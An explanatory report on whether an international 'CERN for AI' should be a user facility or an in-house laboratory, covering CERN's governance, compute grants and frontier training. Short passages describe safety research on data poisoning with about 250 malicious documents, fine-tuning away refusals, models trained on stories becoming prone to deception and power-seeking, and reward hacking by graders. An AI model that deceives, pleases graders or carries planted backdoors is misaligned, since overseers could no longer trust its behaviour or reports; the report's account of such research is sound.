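# User facility or in-house laboratory: two models for an international AI institution

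## What a user facility and an in-house laboratory are

A user facility is a publicly funded installation that lets outside researchers use its equipment. It selects them by reviewing their proposals, and they remain employees of their own universities or institutes. An in-house laboratory employs its own researchers, sets their agenda and owns what they build. Both models are old, and both now have advocates among people who want governments to found a joint institution for artificial intelligence (AI). Many of their proposals are labelled "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

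### Staff and users at CERN

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental body with 25 member states. It runs a chain of accelerators, machines that drive protons or heavier nuclei to nearly the speed of light. In the largest, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), two beams collide inside detectors, building-sized instruments that record the particles the collisions produce. Physicists search the recordings for rare events.

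Most of those physicists do not work for CERN. At the end of 2025 it had 12,639 users and paid for the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff from its own budget, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Another 1,235 people were fellows and graduates, who hold fixed-term, early-career appointments. CERN had about five users for every staff post, but the ratio exaggerates how many users are there on a given day because it is based on a headcount. Some visitors stay for a seminar and others for years, according to CERN's *Our People*. Users do not have to come from member states. At the end of 2024, CERN (2024) counted 2,101 users from institutes in the United States and 472 from institutes in China, though neither country is a member.

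CERN's staff mostly keep a very complicated machine working rather than do particle physics research. Of the 2,660 staff members whom CERN (2020) listed at the end of 2019, only 83 were research physicists, while 1,196 did scientific and engineering work and 864 did technical work. These figures are old and the job categories are crude (a physicist who designs magnets probably counts as an engineer), but the pattern is clear enough. CERN's own doctoral programme is also small compared with the number of doctoral students who work on the experiments. It had 258 students in 2025, while nearly 3,700 doctoral students worked on the experiments.

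Funding is split in a similar way. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, mostly with contributions from its member states, and in 2025 the LHC machine alone required the equivalent of 294 full-time staff. The detectors belong to collaborations, groups of universities and institutes that agree to build and run an experiment together. *Governance of LHC collaborations* (Wells, 2022) explains that each institute makes a "core" contribution in proportion to its share in the experiment, which the collaboration may measure by the number of authors the institute has on the collaboration's papers. The core contribution consists of the components the institute buys and the outside labour it pays for. It excludes the wages of the institute's own staff, so the full cost can be considerably higher than the official one.

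CERN also pays for part of the detectors, as a member of each collaboration. Its share of the material budget was 20 per cent each for CMS and LHCb, 16 per cent for ALICE and 14 per cent for ATLAS, according to figures from a 2009 CERN guide that Cid Vidal reproduces in *LHC Cost*. Outside institutes and their governments covered the rest.

CERN (2008) set out the terms of this arrangement in its *General Conditions Applicable to Experiments at CERN*, which it has since revised. Under the 2008 text, the home institute still employs and pays a visiting researcher, but the researcher is under the authority of CERN's Director-General. An institute keeps ownership of the equipment it brings to Geneva. CERN provides the beam, floor space, offices, cranes, electricity, cooling water and some central computing free of charge, and bills only for special requests. When the experiment ends, the collaboration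 gives back the space, and the institutes have six months from CERN's request to remove their equipment.

### From a proposal to beam time

Users compete for the beam but do not pay for it. Before writing a full proposal, a group can submit an expression of interest or a letter of intent. CERN's *Submission of Documents to the SPSC* lists these forms; the SPSC is the committee for fixed-target experiments, in which a beam strikes a stationary target. According to CERN's guide to its committees' archives, by the time a proposal is ready, the group has usually discussed it at length with many people and assessed its finances and the machine time, equipment and staff it needs.

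The committee then assigns a team of referees. Under CERN's *SPSC Review Procedure*, the referees meet the group regularly and report to the committee, which makes a recommendation. The Research Board, an internal CERN body, makes the final decision.

Once an experiment is approved, CERN signs a memorandum of understanding with the institutes, or with the funding agencies that represent them. The memorandum specifies who supplies which component, by when and with whose money. For large experiments, a review board on which every funding agency has a seat monitors deliveries and approves the yearly budgets. The collaboration builds the detector, shows that it meets CERN's safety rules and installs it, and CERN schedules beam time in line with the committee's recommendation. Each year, the referees also take part in a formal review of every approved experiment within the committee's remit.

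Groups with small requests skip most of this. On a 2011 request form, CERN asked for committee approval only if a group wanted more than 7 days a year at the SPS, its second-largest accelerator, or more than 14 at the smaller PS.

A large experiment, by contrast, commits the host for a long time. Physicists proposed NA61/SHINE, which studies collisions between a beam and a fixed target, in 2006. Under the *NA61 MoU*, CERN gave them an experimental area that an earlier experiment had used and agreed to keep the necessary accelerators running at least until they had completed the approved programme. NA61/SHINE was still taking data in 2025.

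### The American rules for a user facility

CERN's rules grew up around a single field. The United States Department of Energy has had to write more general ones, because its Office of Science funds X-ray sources, supercomputers, a genome institute and a good deal else. In the mid-2020s the Office had 28 user facilities, with several tens of thousands of users a year between them. Dehmer (2012), in *Designation of a User Facility*, set out the conditions that an installation has to meet before it may carry the name:

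- It is open to all interested users, whatever their nationality or institution.
- Merit review, meaning expert judgement of the quality of the proposed work, determines who gets its resources.
- Users pay no fee for non-proprietary work if they intend to publish the results in the open literature. For proprietary work the facility recovers its full cost.
- It has the resources for users to work safely and efficiently.
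- It supports a formal organisation that represents the users.
- It does not compete with a capability that the private sector already offers.

Under the fee rule, the public pays for machine time and gets the results in return. A company that wants to keep its results private can still use the facility, but it must pay a fee.

The condition about the private sector is easy to meet in particle physics, because no company sells time on an equivalent of the LHC. But companies do rent out AI chips and sell access to the best models, so an AI facility under the same rule would have to show that it offers something they do not. It might offer chips to researchers who could never pay the market price, though it is debatable whether a lower price counts as a different capability. It would have a stronger case if it offered deeper access than companies normally give their customers.

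Merit review also covers less of a facility's resources than the list suggests. Dehmer allowed a facility to hold back some resources, such as a director's reserve or a share for its own staff's research, as long as its proposal discussed the arrangement. The DOE Office of Science's *User Statistics Collection Practices, FY 2026* (2025) explains that the department's programme managers allocate most of the computing time at NERSC, the Office's main computing centre for the research it sponsors.

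That document also shows why totals of users can mislead. The Office distinguishes on-site users, remote users and data users, and each facility counts them in its own way. All users of the supercomputing centres are remote users, because they log in from elsewhere. The main users of a network of atmospheric measuring stations are people who download its data. ESnet, the Office's research network, doesn't count the vast majority of the people who use it. A figure for "users" can therefore include anyone from a physicist who lives beside the machine for three years to a student who downloads a file. The supercomputing centres, whose users never need to visit, are the closest precedent for an AI facility.

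### The in-house laboratory

An in-house laboratory hires its researchers, sets their agenda, owns the results and decides what to release. The clearest examples today are the companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ the people who design and train their models, and their managers decide what to train next and how many chips to use. Each company owns its finished models and can sell access to them, publish them for anyone to download, or keep them for internal use. A company that publishes its models, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek does, is still an in-house laboratory because nobody outside the company has a say in that decision.

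| Power | User facility | In-house laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the researchers | Their home institutions hire and pay them | The laboratory hires and pays them |
| Setting the agenda | Users propose projects, and reviewers choose among them | The laboratory's leadership decides |
| Owning the results | Users and their institutions, on the terms of the access agreement | The laboratory |
| Deciding on release | Users publish, in return for free access | The laboratory decides whether, when and to whom |

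The table describes pure cases, but CERN is a hybrid institution, meaning one that runs both a user programme and in-house teams. It has always been one, with the user programme much the larger part by headcount. CERN's staff design, build and run the accelerators, and in that work it behaves much like an in-house laboratory because it employs the designers and owns what they make. According to CERN's annual progress report for 2025, they were preparing a major upgrade of the LHC that year, and in March CERN delivered a feasibility study for a much larger successor, the Future Circular Collider. CERN also has a theory department, whose research led to 269 preprints in 2025.

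Even on the accelerator side, CERN's staff do not decide alone which collider to build, although they design it. The recommendation to build the new collider came from a strategy process that involved particle physicists from all over Europe, most of them employees of other institutions. The CERN Council, where the member states vote, then approved the next phase of work.

CERN differs most from an AI company in how it releases its results. Its founding Convention obliges it to publish them or make them generally available. The 2008 conditions also require the collaborating institutes to strive to publish in open-access journals, and allow CERN and each institute to use the data for their own scientific, non-military purposes. CERN's management therefore has no general power to withhold a discovery. The founding states could make this commitment fairly comfortably for a body that studies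 particle physics, but it would be much harder to make for an institution that builds AI.

### Weights, training and compute

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or sound as numbers, combines them with a huge set of stored numbers called weights, and outputs a prediction, typically of the next fragment of text. The weights make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

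Training sets the model's weights. A program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Later rounds reward the model for good answers and finished tasks.

Running a model means giving it a question and getting an output, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples. A chemist might fine-tune a model to predict reactions better, while someone else might do it so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests.

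All of this uses compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Answering one question takes a few chips for a moment, but the running costs also add up when millions of people ask. A facility can therefore "lend AI equipment" in two ways. It can lend chips, on which users train or run whatever they like, or it can lend access to an existing model.

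### A collider and a model

At a collider, the instrument is separate from the results. The machine stays in its tunnel, and users take home data to analyse. In 2025 the LHC experiments recorded 252 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which CERN distributes to computing centres around the world. CERN gives up very little by sharing the data, because someone who copied the entire archive still could not produce new collisions without a collider.

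A frontier model is both the product of a training run and the instrument people then use to write software or look for new drugs. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The network that carries LHC data between computing centres averaged 70 gigabytes a second in 2025, a rate that would transfer the whole model in about 14 seconds. Anyone with a copy needs chips to run it, but far fewer than it took to train it. They don't need the institution's permission for anything, and the institution cannot take the copy back.

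This upsets the bargain on which user facilities rest. A visiting team at CERN can publish everything without giving away the accelerator, but a team that trains a powerful model on a facility's chips and publishes everything gives the model itself to everyone, including careless people. A team that fine-tunes a facility's model and takes the weights home does something similar on a smaller scale.

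One way around the problem is hosted access, in which the model runs on the institution's own computers and users work with it there without ever receiving the weights. This resembles the arrangement at the collider, where the instrument stays in place and users take home their findings. But the facility needs a frontier model to host, which someone must first have trained.

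## Running a facility that lends compute and models to outside teams

The United States, Britain and the European Union already run public services that lend AI equipment, mostly chips, to outside teams. A few also host models, nearly all of which anyone could download. Someone designing an international facility can copy many of these services' procedures but will find little precedent for lending a frontier model.

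### Four things a facility can lend

The simplest thing to lend is raw compute. Users get a number of chip-hours (one chip for one hour, which most services call a GPU hour) and run whatever they like. Of the four kinds of access, only this one lets an outside team study how a model develops from the start of training. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes two safety projects on Isambard-AI, the university's 5,448-chip machine, that would have been impossible for researchers who could only query a finished model. In one, Geodesic Research and the UK AI Security Institute trained language models from scratch on text that included invented news, articles and fiction about AI. Stories of badly behaved AI made the models more prone to deception and power-seeking. Favourable stories had the opposite effect, which was strong even at 0.1 per cent of the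 data. In the other, the Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in models of very different sizes.

A facility can also let outside teams query a model it hosts. This suits scientists who want AI as a tool, and it allows tests of a model's behaviour from the outside. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), a US government supercomputing centre near Chicago, has offered this since 2025. Chemists use it for ChemGraph, a program in which a language model plans and launches molecular simulations. ALCF points out that companies can change their models without notice, which makes experiments harder to repeat. A facility can keep the same version running. Researchers comparing 15 models needed about 40 per cent less time than if they had set up each one by hand.

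A facility can also let users fine-tune a hosted model. The user uploads examples, the facility runs the extra training and keeps the altered weights, and the user queries the altered model. Users can adapt models to specialised fields this way, or run safety experiments. A researcher could measure how few examples it takes to undo a model's refusals, or deliberately train a model to behave badly and see whether auditors detect it. The facility has to store a separate version for each team, and some of those versions will do things that the original would refuse.

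The deepest form of access lets users inspect a model's weights and its internal states, which are the numbers it computes between receiving a question and giving an answer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with a supercomputing centre in Illinois, specialises in this. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that customers of commercial services see only a model's inputs and outputs, while NDIF's users can read and change every step between. A researcher who suspects that some internal pattern tracks whether a statement is true can overwrite the pattern mid-calculation and see if the answer changes. Users write the experiment with free software, try it on a small model on their own computers and then send the same code to NDIF, which runs it on a large model already in memory. Some experiments last a fraction of a second, so many people can share one copy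 of the model.

NDIF can give users this much access because it hosts models whose weights are public. A facility hosting a secret model would have to limit what users export, since anyone who can read all the weights can also copy them.

### Where the lent model comes from

All of this except raw compute requires a model to lend. The cheapest source is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. ALCF's catalogue for its service includes Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google and gpt-oss from OpenAI, along with models from Mistral and Nvidia. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a similar service, and its computing facility, OLCF, lists gpt-oss and a few smaller models for it. With open weights, the host can let users look inside a model or retrain it without a company's cooperation.

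But the facility can lend only the models that developers have chosen to give away, and a company that sells access to its best model has a reason to publish a weaker one. Developers may also stop publishing models, and politics or security rules can narrow the choice further. ALCF's catalogue, for whatever reason, contains no models from Chinese developers, although firms such as DeepSeek publish strong ones.

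The second source is an agreement with a company. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme through which US agencies and companies lend AI equipment to researchers, has several. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its providers of model services, but lists cloud computing from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". The weakness of this arrangement is that a facility that depends on donors can lose part of its equipment between one call for proposals and the next.

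Safety research often requires more access to a model than ordinary queries provide. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that an institution studying the safety of frontier models would need "privileged, structured access" to the companies' models, as well as to their training data and other design material. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voluntarily committed to opening their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts that these commitments will have much effect without legal requirements. It also reports that companies worry some kinds of testing might require a copy of the model, which could harm them commercially and spread the model before anyone has tested it properly.

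The researchers could work on the company's machines instead. The company would then control the conditions and could watch what they test, which could make their judgement less independent. Chatham House suggests that an international institution might be unusually well placed to negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them. It also says that research on the inner workings of models may not need the latest ones. That is plausible for developing methods, but less so for finding out whether a new model has a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked.

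An institution can also train its own model, so that it knows what went into the training data and can grant any kind of access it likes. Argonne trained AuroraGPT and offers it alongside the downloaded models. On a larger scale, OpenEuroLLM (2025), a publicly funded project to build open language models for all official EU languages, received over 10 million chip-hours on four European supercomputers. But training takes chips away from users and may still produce a mediocre model. According to the Council of the EU (2025), even the largest machines in Europe's current programme, with up to 25,000 advanced processors, can develop only "middle-range AI models".

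### From the call to the final report

Whatever it lends, a facility has to decide how often to invite proposals. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) had a single deadline in July 2026 and covered six priority areas, among them fusion energy and medical research. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, allocates time on the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI. NAIRR accepts proposals at any time and reviews them roughly once a month. The EU's scheme for scientists is also open continuously, but it has cut-off dates. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) specifies that awards follow the order in which proposals arrived. (EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and 37 participating states buy and share supercomputers.)

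A single deadline lets reviewers compare all the proposals with each other. But a rolling call lets researchers apply without waiting, which matters in a field where a good question can become outdated in half a year. Allocating compute in order of arrival is the quickest rule to apply, but it favours people who are fast at paperwork, and there may be no capacity left for an excellent late proposal.

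These services have narrower eligibility rules than the American user facilities, which are open to users from any institution. NAIRR requires everyone on a research project to work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, although only a few of its resources require US citizenship. According to EuroHPC JU, the list of countries eligible for the EU's share of time on older machines covers more than 40, including Iceland and Tunisia. Taxpayers presumably find a national limit easier to accept. An international institution would have to decide whether to accept applications only from member states' researchers or, as CERN does, from others too.

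A facility needs separate rules for companies. Britain admits them but requires them to pay part of a project's cost. Under the open access call, free compute can make up at most 70 per cent of the cost of a small firm's industrial research project, or 45 per cent if the work is closer to a product. NAIRR instead requires users to make their research products openly available.

Someone then has to judge the proposals, though the review can be very light for small requests. UKRI (2025) has a member of staff check entry-level applications, and EuroHPC JU gives its smallest industrial grants after an eligibility check and a technical assessment. A request for ten thousand chip-hours doesn't need a panel of professors, and a beginner who gets a small grant quickly can use it to work out what a larger project would need.

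For large requests, the UK uses distributed peer review, in which applicants each review up to five of the other applicants' proposals. Anyone who fails to return the reviews on time loses their own application. UKRI divides the reviewers into pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. It then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority and the middle tier gets what is left, with a partial lottery if there isn't enough for everyone.

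Having applicants review each other's proposals solves the problem of finding reviewers, since experts are scarce and most of them are applying anyway. Using a lottery to choose between closely ranked proposals is also sensible, because reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but their ranking of the 30th against the 31st is mostly noise. However, the reviewers are only as good as the applicants. A panel of outside experts would be better at spotting a fashionable project with no substance, though it would take longer. Peer review for EuroHPC JU's largest conventional supercomputing grants takes six months, according to its *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026).

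| Route | Grant | Selection | Time to access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Playground | Small test grants for industry | Eligibility and technical checks | 2 working days | EuroHPC JU |
| EU Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 chip-hours for industry | Rolling assessment | Approval in 4 working days | LUMI |
| EU AI for science | Six months | Technical and peer review | Within a month of the cut-off | EuroHPC JU |
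| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 chip-hours over 3 months | Light check by staff | Up to 2 months | UKRI |
| UK open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million chip-hours over 6 or 12 months | Fellow applicants, then a partial lottery | 38 days from deadline to earliest start | UKRI |
| US start-up project | One resource for up to 3 months | Online form | Review within 2 weeks | Dahan and colleagues |
| US research project | Up to 12 months | Two or more reviewers, then a matching committee | Up to 3 months, then 1 to 3 weeks to set up | Dahan and colleagues |

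Reviewers of a compute request also look for things that matter less in a grant application. NAIRR's reviewers want to see how applicants estimated the hours they need, preferably from test runs, and whether the team could start immediately. The UK's reviewers ask whether progress depends on more compute. They also score how applicants handle ethical questions, though this is a much weaker filter than reviewing projects for danger.

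Allocation turns a list of approved projects into time on particular machines. At NAIRR, a matching committee with a representative from every provider can change both the amount of compute a project gets and the machine it runs on. Unused chip-hours can't be stored, so facilities put an end date on every grant. UKRI also sets usage quotas over a project's life, to keep access predictable and fair, and reserves the right to pause users when an urgent national need arises. An international facility would need a similar clause with an agreed definition of "urgent", because its member states will disagree about which needs qualify.

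The user agreement can be short if the facility lends only chips. In Britain, users accept the terms by logging in. In the EU, users agree to acknowledge the facility in their publications, help publicise the work and submit a report. An agreement for model access must also state who owns a fine-tuned version, what users may take away, what happens to the altered weights when the project ends and how the facility keeps users' own work confidential.

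Technical support is easy to underrate. In a study of European start-ups, the policy institute interface found that the companies valued local human help as much as free compute, and that they also wanted little bureaucracy and an easy way to switch between public and commercial machines. Support staff are expensive, so facilities try to reduce the need for them. NAIRR asks applicants in advance what help they will require, and ALCF runs a chatbot that answers questions from its documentation. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) has a five-year award to run an operations centre for NAIRR. The centre's tasks include training and user support, according to NSF, the US science funding agency. NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, so the support load is considerable.

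When a project ends, its users report to the facility, which can ask for a single page or a full account of publications, hours used and failed runs. The full account is more work for users, but it gives the next round of reviewers a record of which teams used their hours well.

### What 500 projects get from one machine

Merit review decides who gets compute, but it cannot create more of it. Take a machine with 24,000 chips that are busy 85 per cent of the time, about the size of the largest of the EU's AI Factories. These are centres built around AI supercomputers, and the EU has selected 19 of them, along with 13 associated "antennas". A year has 8,760 hours, so:

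24,000 × 8,760 × 0.85 ≈ 179 million chip-hours a year

179 million ÷ 500 projects ≈ 357,000 chip-hours each

That sounds like a lot, but it amounts to about 41 chips running around the clock for a year.

The conversion from chip-hours to training operations (single additions and multiplications) assumes a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 at the precision commonly used for training. It also assumes that training software achieves 40 per cent of that peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One chip-hour then yields 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The whole machine produces about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, and each project gets about 5 × 10²³.

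A project can do useful work with that share. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so the share would train a model with 8 billion weights on about 10 trillion fragments. The share is far too small to train a frontier model. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. That is about 86 times one project's share, and Llama 3.1 is no longer close to the frontier.

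Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models, so this comparison uses a planned facility in place of a current training run. EuroHPC JU plans "AI Gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced processors, to train the next generation of models. If 100,000 of the chips assumed above spent 90 days on one model at 85 per cent use, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about what the 24,000-chip machine performs in a year and about 500 times one project's share, and newer chips would widen the gap.

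The 85 per cent figure suits long training jobs that wait in a queue, but it is optimistic for interactive work, such as answering queries. In Computing's *Even CERN has to queue for GPUs*, the CERN engineer Ricardo Rocha put chip use for such work at only 20 to 30 per cent, because demand comes in bursts. At 25 per cent, each of the 500 projects would get about 105,000 chip-hours.

Existing facilities spread their compute even more thinly. Isambard-AI powered around 1,000 projects in its first year. If it too was busy 85 per cent of the time, each project got about 41,000 chip-hours on average. The open access call offered 8 million chip-hours, enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. Demand from a single country could also fill the machine in the example. GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, received requests for 171 million chip-hours in 2025.

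A facility can respond by giving larger shares of its compute to fewer projects. OpenEuroLLM's grant is about 28 times the share in the example, although some of the chips it covers are older and slower. For each grant of that size, the facility turns away a few dozen ordinary projects, and reviewers who are used to judging many small proposals may be reluctant to risk so much compute on one project.

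The alternative is to give outside teams time on a bigger machine, as RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is meant to do. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes RAISE as a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI". It is to buy time for researchers at the gigafactories, with priority for EU-funded projects, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026), and the gigafactories don't exist yet. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), one set of bids was due on 3 December 2026 and the other is due in February 2027.

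### How to tell that a facility is failing

Long queues are the easiest failure to see, provided that the facility measures the full time from application to first result, including review, set-up and the wait for free chips. Every call for Isambard-AI has had more demand than it could meet, and EuroHPC JU warns applicants that some parts of its machines may be unavailable.

Users of hosted models also face queues. Woodie (2026) reports in *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* that Argonne's service offers roughly 35 models but has only about 10 loaded at a time. On the Sophia machine, 5 of the 10 nodes (groups of eight chips) keep popular models ready, while the other 5 rotate through the rest. The first person to request a model that isn't loaded may wait 10 to 15 minutes, or longer if the machine is full. That wait is tolerable for an overnight batch of questions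 but very frustrating in a conversation. Demand is growing because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by querying a model repeatedly, generate far more requests than people do. Salim (2026), in *ALCF Inference Service*, names more capacity as a main concern for 2026 and lists a much larger machine, with 2,688 chips, among the service's hardware.

Grants that are too small to matter are harder to spot, because users propose what they think they can get and then seem satisfied doing modest work. The average grant size reveals little, since projects vary so much in scale. A team at the University of Manchester used 384 chip-hours, or eight chips for two days, to retrain a weather model to predict air pollution, while a company developing blood tests for dementia received a million chip-hours. Better signs are the share of requested hours that successful projects receive and the number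 of teams that finish their work on a commercial cloud. It also helps to ask applicants what they would have proposed with ten times as much compute.

A facility's total of compute hours can look healthy even when many of those hours are on old, slow chips. In January 2026 NAIRR's federally supported machines included 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, but also 472 V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 and which have about an eighth of the H100's peak speed for AI training. A facility that counts an hour on each as equal misleads its users, and probably its funders. When users queue for the newest machine while an older one stands idle, the facility should replace the older one or give it to classes and beginners.

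The age of its hardware also limits which models a facility can host. Each of Sophia's nodes has 320 gigabytes of chip memory. Storing a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take at least four of the ten nodes. The same model fits on one node of Minerva, a newer Argonne machine.

The last failure is lending a model well behind the frontier. This can undermine a safety researcher's whole project, since results on a weaker model may not carry over to the ones people use, though it may hardly matter to a chemist who wants the same model for three years. The facility can measure the gap by running the same tests every few months on its own best model and on the best commercial ones. It should also watch whether users start paying for commercial access out of their grants. Chatham House warns that being "behind the curve" may also make public institutions less attractive to work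 for, so a facility with an outdated model could lose the staff it needs to catch up.

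## Running a laboratory that builds its own frontier models

Unlike a facility that lends models trained by others, an in-house laboratory trains its own. It has to keep training new ones to stay near the frontier, because rival developers replace their best models every few months.

### From a research direction to a finished model

The laboratory's leaders begin by deciding what the next model should do better than the last, such as carrying out long software tasks, and which technical idea might make that possible. The idea may concern the training method or the architecture, which is the arrangement of the calculations a model performs with its weights. Most ideas fail. Some improve a small model but not a large one, which is expensive to discover late.

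Staff then gather data, mostly text and code from the public internet. They remove duplicates and junk, take out the questions they will later use to test the model, and choose how much of each kind of material to include. Including more code usually improves the model's programming but leaves less room for other material, such as medical or Finnish text. Worked solutions from experts are harder to find, so developers pay for them and keep them private.

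Nobody can afford to try every recipe at full size. Developers train many small models instead and extrapolate, because a model's error in predicting the next fragment falls fairly regularly as training grows:

error ≈ E + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the number of training operations, E is the error that remains however long training goes on, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from the small runs. A recipe with a higher b gains more from each increase in scale, so it can have a higher error than another recipe in small models but a lower error in large ones. To choose the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, Meta used test runs of at most 10²² operations. The full run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 4,000 times as many. The formula predicts error well, but it is a poor guide to how well the model will perform in a particular field, such as contract law.

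The next step is the large training run, which uses thousands of chips at once. By then the team has fixed the architecture, and changing it halfway usually means starting again. Hardware also fails often at this scale. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. The training program therefore saves copies of the weights as it goes, and engineers restart from the latest one. They also watch for sudden jumps in the error, which can make them return to an earlier copy.

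The model this run produces can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Staff train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Honesty is much harder to score than a mathematics problem with a known answer, which is easy, and a careless scoring rule will train the model to please the grader. Generating all those attempts takes a great deal of compute.

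Testers then measure the model's skills, look for dangerous abilities and check how it behaves when it appears to be unobserved. If they find that it can help someone make a pathogen, the laboratory can train it to refuse such requests. This is fairly cheap, but others may be able to undo it. The laboratory can instead remove the relevant texts from the data and repeat the large run.

After that, the leaders decide whether and how to release the model. Users soon find failures that the tests missed, and staff use what they learn to build the next model. The finished model also writes code, grades answers and produces training examples for its successor. By this time the small experiments for that successor are usually well under way.

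### Why developers keep the steps together

If a public programme gave each step to a different institution, with one university cleaning the data, a second designing the architecture and a company running the large machine, problems would take longer to diagnose, because they often surface several steps after their cause. If a finished model is bad at long software tasks, the data may contain too little code, the architecture may handle long inputs badly, or the reinforcement learning may reward short answers. To find out, staff have to rerun parts of all three steps with the same software. Colleagues in one laboratory can start the same afternoon, whereas institutions with separate grants would first have to agree on whose problem it was.

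Demand for compute is also very uneven. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that the most capable systems take months to train and need a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time. Only a few companies could manage such a run, and only once or twice a year. Between large runs, the same chips run many small experiments.

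Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and unreleased models rather than on the final training runs of the models it released. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model of December 2024, but that figure excludes the earlier research. A government that budgets only for one big training run may therefore leave out most of the compute it needs.

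Developers want priority access to one large pool of chips because the head of research must be able to stop 300 small jobs at short notice when the large run needs the chips, or stop the large run when a small job reveals a mistake. A user facility can't do this without breaking its promises to outside teams, each of which has an allocation and a deadline.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, gives a further reason in its *Frontier AI initiative*. It proposes that large public computing centres supply the chips and RAISE coordinate Europe's existing researchers, while a new laboratory does the work that is "best done in-house", meaning research with security risks or military uses, which needs careful oversight. This argument is narrower than the technical one, because a laboratory with no secrets would still want its data and training teams under the same management.

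### The case that a group of countries could do it

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, is the most developed feasibility case. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and hardware but too little to sustain frontier development alone, could build competitive models together.

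The blueprint's first step is to pool compute. The cost of running a model grows with the number of people who use it, so each country can pay for its own use. The cost of training a model is the same whether one country uses it or twenty. Sharing therefore saves the most on training, which no single bridge power can afford for long. By the blueprint's count, in October 2025 the United States had known chips equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s and China had 231,000, while the other G7 countries together had only 79,000. In the near term, the blueprint relies on public supercomputers such as Jupiter in Germany, with 24,000 chips, and Alice Recoque in France. It also expected five of the planned European gigafactories by 2027.

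The laboratory would concentrate its work at a few core sites, fewer than it has member states, so that each has enough good researchers. Some training could run across data centres in several countries. GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on a version of this called federated learning, in which each centre keeps its own data and contributes only to a shared model. But according to the blueprint, chips in one place will still perform somewhat better.

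Since the partnership could not outspend American companies, it would have to choose its projects carefully. The blueprint recommends many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs, with an emphasis on reliability, which companies and governments need before they can trust AI with sensitive work. It cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as developers that came fairly close to the frontier for less money. But each is a company with a single management, so they are better evidence that a developer can succeed on a smaller budget than that a multinational partnership can.

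Finally, the blueprint argues that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". A good but second-best model would still raise productivity, reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and give its owners some weight in negotiations over AI rules. Even a failed attempt would leave behind datasets, computing centres and officials who understand the technology.

That last claim seems to conflict with another passage, according to which only "frontier-competitive capabilities" would protect members from dependence and weakness. Both can be true if "competitive" means close behind the frontier, but how close is close enough depends on the use. A year-old model could be good enough for a hospital, but probably not for a country defending its networks against attackers who use the newest models.

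Using open-weight models would be cheaper than building frontier models in-house. The blueprint estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by more than six months overall, but by only about three months in certain capabilities. It objects to relying on them because licences can restrict military use and governments may block the release of dangerous models. It adds that followers have to keep paying to catch up while the leaders earn money to pull further ahead.

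### The case that a new laboratory would stay behind

The last of those points also counts against the blueprint's own proposal, since a new laboratory would start behind the leaders. Some opponents of a "CERN for AI", who would prefer a treaty with red lines and an inspectorate, expect a new public laboratory to stay two to three generations behind unless the leaders pause. Merging the leading companies into one project would avoid the problem, but these opponents consider it politically unrealistic.

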